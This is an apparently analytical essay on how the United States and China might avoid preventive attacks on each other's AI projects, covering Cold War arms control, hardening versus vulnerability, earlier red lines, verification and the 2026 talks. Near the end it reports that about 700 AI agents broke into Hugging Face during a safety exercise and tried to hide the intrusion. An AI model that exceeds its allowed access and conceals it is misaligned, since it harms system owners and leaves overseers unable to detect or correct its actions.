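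Global Times, a newspaper under the Chinese Communist Party, called the study "highly inflammatory" and compared using force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It pointed out that one of CNAS's founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and that the study's lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. It warned that such ideas might become official policy, and noted that Stokes had acknowledged the danger of military escalation.

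The newspaper often takes a harsher tone than Chinese diplomats, so its reaction is only a rough guide to official thinking. CNAS found that China's approach to AGI was messy and still developing. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. If CNAS is right, China's leaders may not yet think they must stop an American AGI by a particular date.

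Chinese officials could still come to fear an American attack. Global Times warned that any country's supercomputers, chip plants, power grids or communications hubs might be labelled a strategic threat. It did not treat the strikes as something China could avoid by stopping one especially dangerous kind of research. A Chinese official who understood the idea that way would see little safety in giving up AGI and good reason to protect the whole industry.

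## Measures that make waiting safer

A government can hold off on attacking if it expects to be safe even after waiting too long. The superpowers spent much of the Cold War trying to create that safety through their choice of weapons and through agreements. Several proposals for calming an AI race borrow from these efforts.

### The Cold War record

The United States sent its first submarine with Polaris nuclear missiles on patrol in November 1960, and the Soviet Union had a comparable fleet by about 1970. An attacker had little hope of finding all the submarines at sea, so it could no longer expect to escape retaliation. In terms of the F/S threshold, this raised F towards S. The early submarine missiles were also too inaccurate to destroy missiles in hardened silos, so they gave the other side little new reason to fear a first strike. That changed around 1990 with the American Trident II,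 which was accurate enough to hit silos. Secure submarines hurt governments that hoped to win a nuclear war by starting it and, if Kahn was right, allies that relied on an American threat to start one.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let each superpower defend only two areas against missiles, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. Because defences work best against the few missiles that survive a first strike, the ban on nationwide defences kept retaliation reliable. Supporters also hoped it would remove a reason to build more missiles, but both sides went on adding warheads. The treaty also left both countries' citizens with no protection, even from an accidental launch. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea.

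The treaty did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and extra warheads make a first strike easier. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying each silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 200 missiles, twice as many as it has. With ten per missile, it could destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. In 1993 the American and Russian presidents signed START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The ban would have affected Russia more, because Russia kept a larger share of its warheads on such missiles. START II never came into force, and Russia abandoned it the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The United States still reduced its own land-based missiles to one warhead each by 2014.

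During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so in 1963 their governments set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. It proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft leaving American carriers were going to the ship's aid. Soviet vessels watching the carriers could see whether this was true. A hotline may be much less useful when the other side cannot check the message.

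It is hard to tell how much any of these measures contributed to the nuclear peace. The Berlin and Cuba crises came before most of them, which fits the idea that they helped, but the Able Archer scare came after the submarines, the treaty and the hotline. The case for survivable forces is based mainly on calculations about a first strike, and the case for hotlines is based on a few episodes.

### Protect, threaten or reassure

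In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project. A country can protect the project, threaten to respond, or reassure the rival.

Protection is meant to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. A developer can harden its buildings and software, conceal them, defend them actively or keep spare capacity elsewhere, perhaps in allied countries. Most of these measures require spending money and slowing research in advance, and an attacker can still look for any remaining weak point. Protection also deters poorly when an attacker has little to lose, since a hacker with a one-in-fifty chance of success may still find it worth trying. Mueller notes that the same logic could extend to destroying the rival's means of attack before it uses them, which might start the war that protection was meant to prevent.

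A threat to respond in kind may not deter an attack, because a country that is losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its own AI industry to wreck the leader's. The American and Chinese nuclear arsenals probably discourage a large bombing campaign against data centres, but neither government is likely to use them over a small act of sabotage, especially if it cannot prove who was responsible. Building data centres near towns would make retaliation more believable, because an attack would kill civilians and make escalation more likely, but it would also put the townspeople in danger.

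Reassurance is meant to make peace more attractive to the rival. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who foresaw a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel much like Japan's leaders in 1941, who were desperate enough to begin a disastrous war. The United States could offer joint research, shared technology or more openness about its plans. Such offers work best if the benefits continue only while both sides behave well. But a suspicious government will usually judge a rival more by its actions than by its promises, and a bad reputation takes a long time to change.

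These approaches often conflict. Shared technology may calm a rival while giving it better tools for an attack, and the forces a country needs for retaliation could also strike first. Better methods of tracing cyberattacks are an exception. They make retaliation more credible and false accusations less likely, and they mainly disadvantage governments that want to attack in secret.

Mueller is optimistic about deterrence because, historically, hostile states have usually refrained from attacking each other. He is less confident about deterring small or deniable attacks, which are the most plausible kind against an AI project.

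### The dispute over hardening

When a country hardens its AI laboratories, a rival cannot easily tell whether it fears saboteurs or wants to finish a superintelligence without interruption.

Mueller and Mazarr both favour protection. Hendrycks and Khoja give nearly the opposite advice, to keep AI projects "visible and vulnerable" to rivals. They expect a secretive, heavily hardened race to cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. They also think cautious governments would reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating. If both sides can see and disrupt each other's projects, they have the means to enforce an agreement.

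The earlier strike-or-wait example partly supports them, since the prospect of hardening alone led the threatener to attack at once. A rival has more time to think when the project is exposed.

A threatener is also more likely to attack an exposed project by mistake. With the same losses as before, a threatener whose strike has an 80% chance of working needs to be only 25% sure of the danger. If hardening cuts the strike's chance of working to 40%, the threatener has to be more than 50% sure. Hendrycks and Khoja worry mostly about the period while a country is hardening its projects, whereas Mazarr's argument is strongest once the hardening is complete.

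Mazarr's comparison with the secure retaliatory forces of the Cold War is imperfect. A government could tolerate a rival's missile in a silo because it could deter the rival from firing it, but a rival's well-protected laboratory keeps working towards the outcome the government fears.

Leaving AI projects exposed to sabotage would hurt the leading country most, because it has the most to lose. Mueller adds that the United States would find it hard to make itself vulnerable on purpose, because its AI industry is large, has plenty of spare capacity and is mostly privately owned. Hardening them against sabotage would hurt the trailing country more, because it might lose its last means of stopping the leader.

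Some kinds of protection should alarm a rival less than others. A laboratory can guard its models against theft without making its buildings bombproof. A country hardening a site might also let in foreign inspectors, so that its rival could still see what was happening there even if it could no longer destroy the site. But inspections might do little to reassure a government that feared superintelligence.

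### Preparing to come second

A country can protect its own attempt to reach AGI first, but it can also protect itself against what a rival might do with AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States do some of both by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. Their strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

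The strike-or-wait example shows why better defences could make a government more patient. Suppose they meant that the threatener would lose 60 instead of 100 if the rival succeeded. Waiting would then be slightly better than striking, even though the rival was still hardening its sites. Waiting becomes the better choice once the loss falls below about 63.

Fearon's suggestions for protecting nuclear forces would serve the same purpose, and he gives similar advice about conventional missiles. Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the western Pacific, but the United States could make more of its own missiles likely to survive by putting them on submarines and mobile launchers. He also recommends backup communications and secure control systems.

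Measures that make waiting safer have some historical support. Israel's territorial buffer in October 1973 and missile submarines during the Cold War both made it easier to wait rather than strike first. A state that hoped to coerce its rivals with AGI would be worse off if they prepared, and taxpayers would have to fund defences against weapons that may never exist.

Lack of time could be a bigger problem. In 2025 Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, but by late 2026 some forecasters expected superhuman AI researchers the following year. A fleet of submarines takes more than a year to build, so a government in a hurry would have to concentrate on quicker measures, such as disconnecting vital systems from other networks and practising how to work without them.

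### A promise not to attack

Mazarr's own plan, Resilient Equilibrium, also relies mainly on resilience, which he extends to society as a whole, including power grids, disaster recovery and public training. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind.

Mazarr's most distinctive proposal is a formal commitment by the United States and China not to preempt each other's AI progress, which is the opposite of MAIM. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to be enough, but he sees them as a basis for other steps, such as working together to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

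The closest precedent is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. It survived serious fighting in 1999 and 2025, but by then both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the agreement may have added little protection. A similar agreement between the United States and China might require them to exchange lists of AI sites, as India and Pakistan do with nuclear sites. If the agreement broke down, either country could use the other's list to choose targets.

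The pledge would restrain a trailing country more than a leading one, because the trailing country has more reason to stop its rival. It would protect reckless projects as well as careful ones. If a Chinese laboratory seemed about to lose control of its system, the pledge would bar the United States from sabotaging it, even though the loss of control might harm the whole world.

Mazarr can accept these drawbacks more easily because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, with no single moment at which one country could gain total control. If he is wrong, a frightened government would probably break its promise when it mattered most. His advice to keep pace in AI might also weaken the reassurance, because investing heavily to keep up looks much like trying to pull ahead.

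### Drawing the red line earlier

MIRI prefers an earlier red line than MAIM's, at advanced chips or large data centres. It is meant to keep countries from developing the most advanced AI at all, whereas MAIM's is meant to deter one especially dangerous stage of the work.

Suppose a government needs two months to detect a violation, two to agree on a response and one to act. If the red line is fully automated research, and superintelligence would follow four months later, the response comes a month too late. If the red line instead forbids building the data centre needed for that research, and construction takes 14 months, the government has 18 months, 13 more than it needs.

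A state that can safely wait could use the extra time to check its evidence. Suppose 5% of projects break the rules, and an inspection detects 90% of violations but wrongly accuses 10% of honest projects. After one inspection reports a violation, the chance that it is real is only about 32%. After two such reports, it is 81%, provided the inspections are independent. Inspectors who use the same methods may make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

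MIRI concedes that this approach would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. Those who would lose out include patients who might have been cured by drugs that AI helped to discover, and companies that make chips or rent out computing power. The effect on the two rivals would depend on the terms. If the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, a freeze at existing levels would preserve its lead, while an equal limit for both could force it to give up most of that lead. The United States would therefore have reason to prefer the freeze, and China the equal limit.

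The limit on computing power would also have to become stricter over time. If a dangerous system needs eight times the permitted computing power today, and better algorithms halve the amount needed every year, the safety margin disappears in three years. Governments would have to renegotiate the limit repeatedly, each time giving up more of AI's ordinary uses.

An earlier line would still have to be enforced. MIRI recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium on advanced AI in 2023 and said its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A country might then be bombed for having too many chips, long before it had a dangerous AI. Whoever made the threat would at least have time to try talks and sanctions first.

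Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier red lines if automated research proves too close to superintelligence. They think inspections set up to enforce MAIM could also help enforce the new lines.

### What inspectors would have to see

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Mueller, doubt that governments could verify limits on AI itself. Inspectors checking an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms and training data and learn how the country uses it. That could reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses, whereas inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's armed forces. Military and civilian AI are also hard to tell apart, and Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of problems a "dead zone" for arms control.

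Their objection is weaker against limits on chips and data centres. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without reading any code, which is a point in favour of MIRI's early red lines. However, these checks would not show what the chips were doing, so they could not replace closer inspection if the red line were automated research.

Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI easy to tell from civilian AI, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. They cite long-range missiles and space rockets as a precedent. The superpowers deployed the two in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos while the space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because those left out could lose valuable government contracts.

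Making military AI easy to recognise could reduce some false alarms, but it would do little to ease the pressure to strike before a rival builds superintelligence, because the most feared research might take place in an unmarked commercial laboratory.

### The US–China talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on the dangers of AI in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said China naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in further talks revived in the spring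 of 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), records a new dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry described both in similar terms. It also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

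Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. With President Vladimir Putin of Russia, they jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). China promised greater cooperation on AI in its written account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi also called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

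American officials made more specific claims after the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

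Even a written rule on human involvement would do little to stop a preventive attack, since a president could follow it and still decide to bomb a data centre. Neither government announced inspections, a limit on automated AI research or a promise not to attack the other's AI projects.

The incident channel could be more useful, because AI systems have already broken into other people's computers without orders. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it. If American agents did this to a Chinese power company, Beijing might think it was under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in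 was not an attack.

Simply saying that the intrusion was an accident would not be very convincing, because an attacker would say the same. Washington could be more convincing by telling Beijing which systems the agents had entered and how to shut them out, which a government that wanted the attack to succeed would be unlikely to do. The channel would mostly disadvantage states that planned to sabotage a rival and call it an accident, although such a state might also use it to make the excuse sound more official.

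Before any of this can work, both governments need to know about incidents in their own countries. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. The September announcements left open what counts as an incident and who would answer a call.

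More ambitious measures look unlikely for now. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In September Trump had told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes", and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News. This stance rules out much of the transparency that Mazarr, MIRI and MAIM's supporters want.

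Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate how much AGI could increase its power, because an insecure rival may believe the exaggeration. The White House now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI of every kind.
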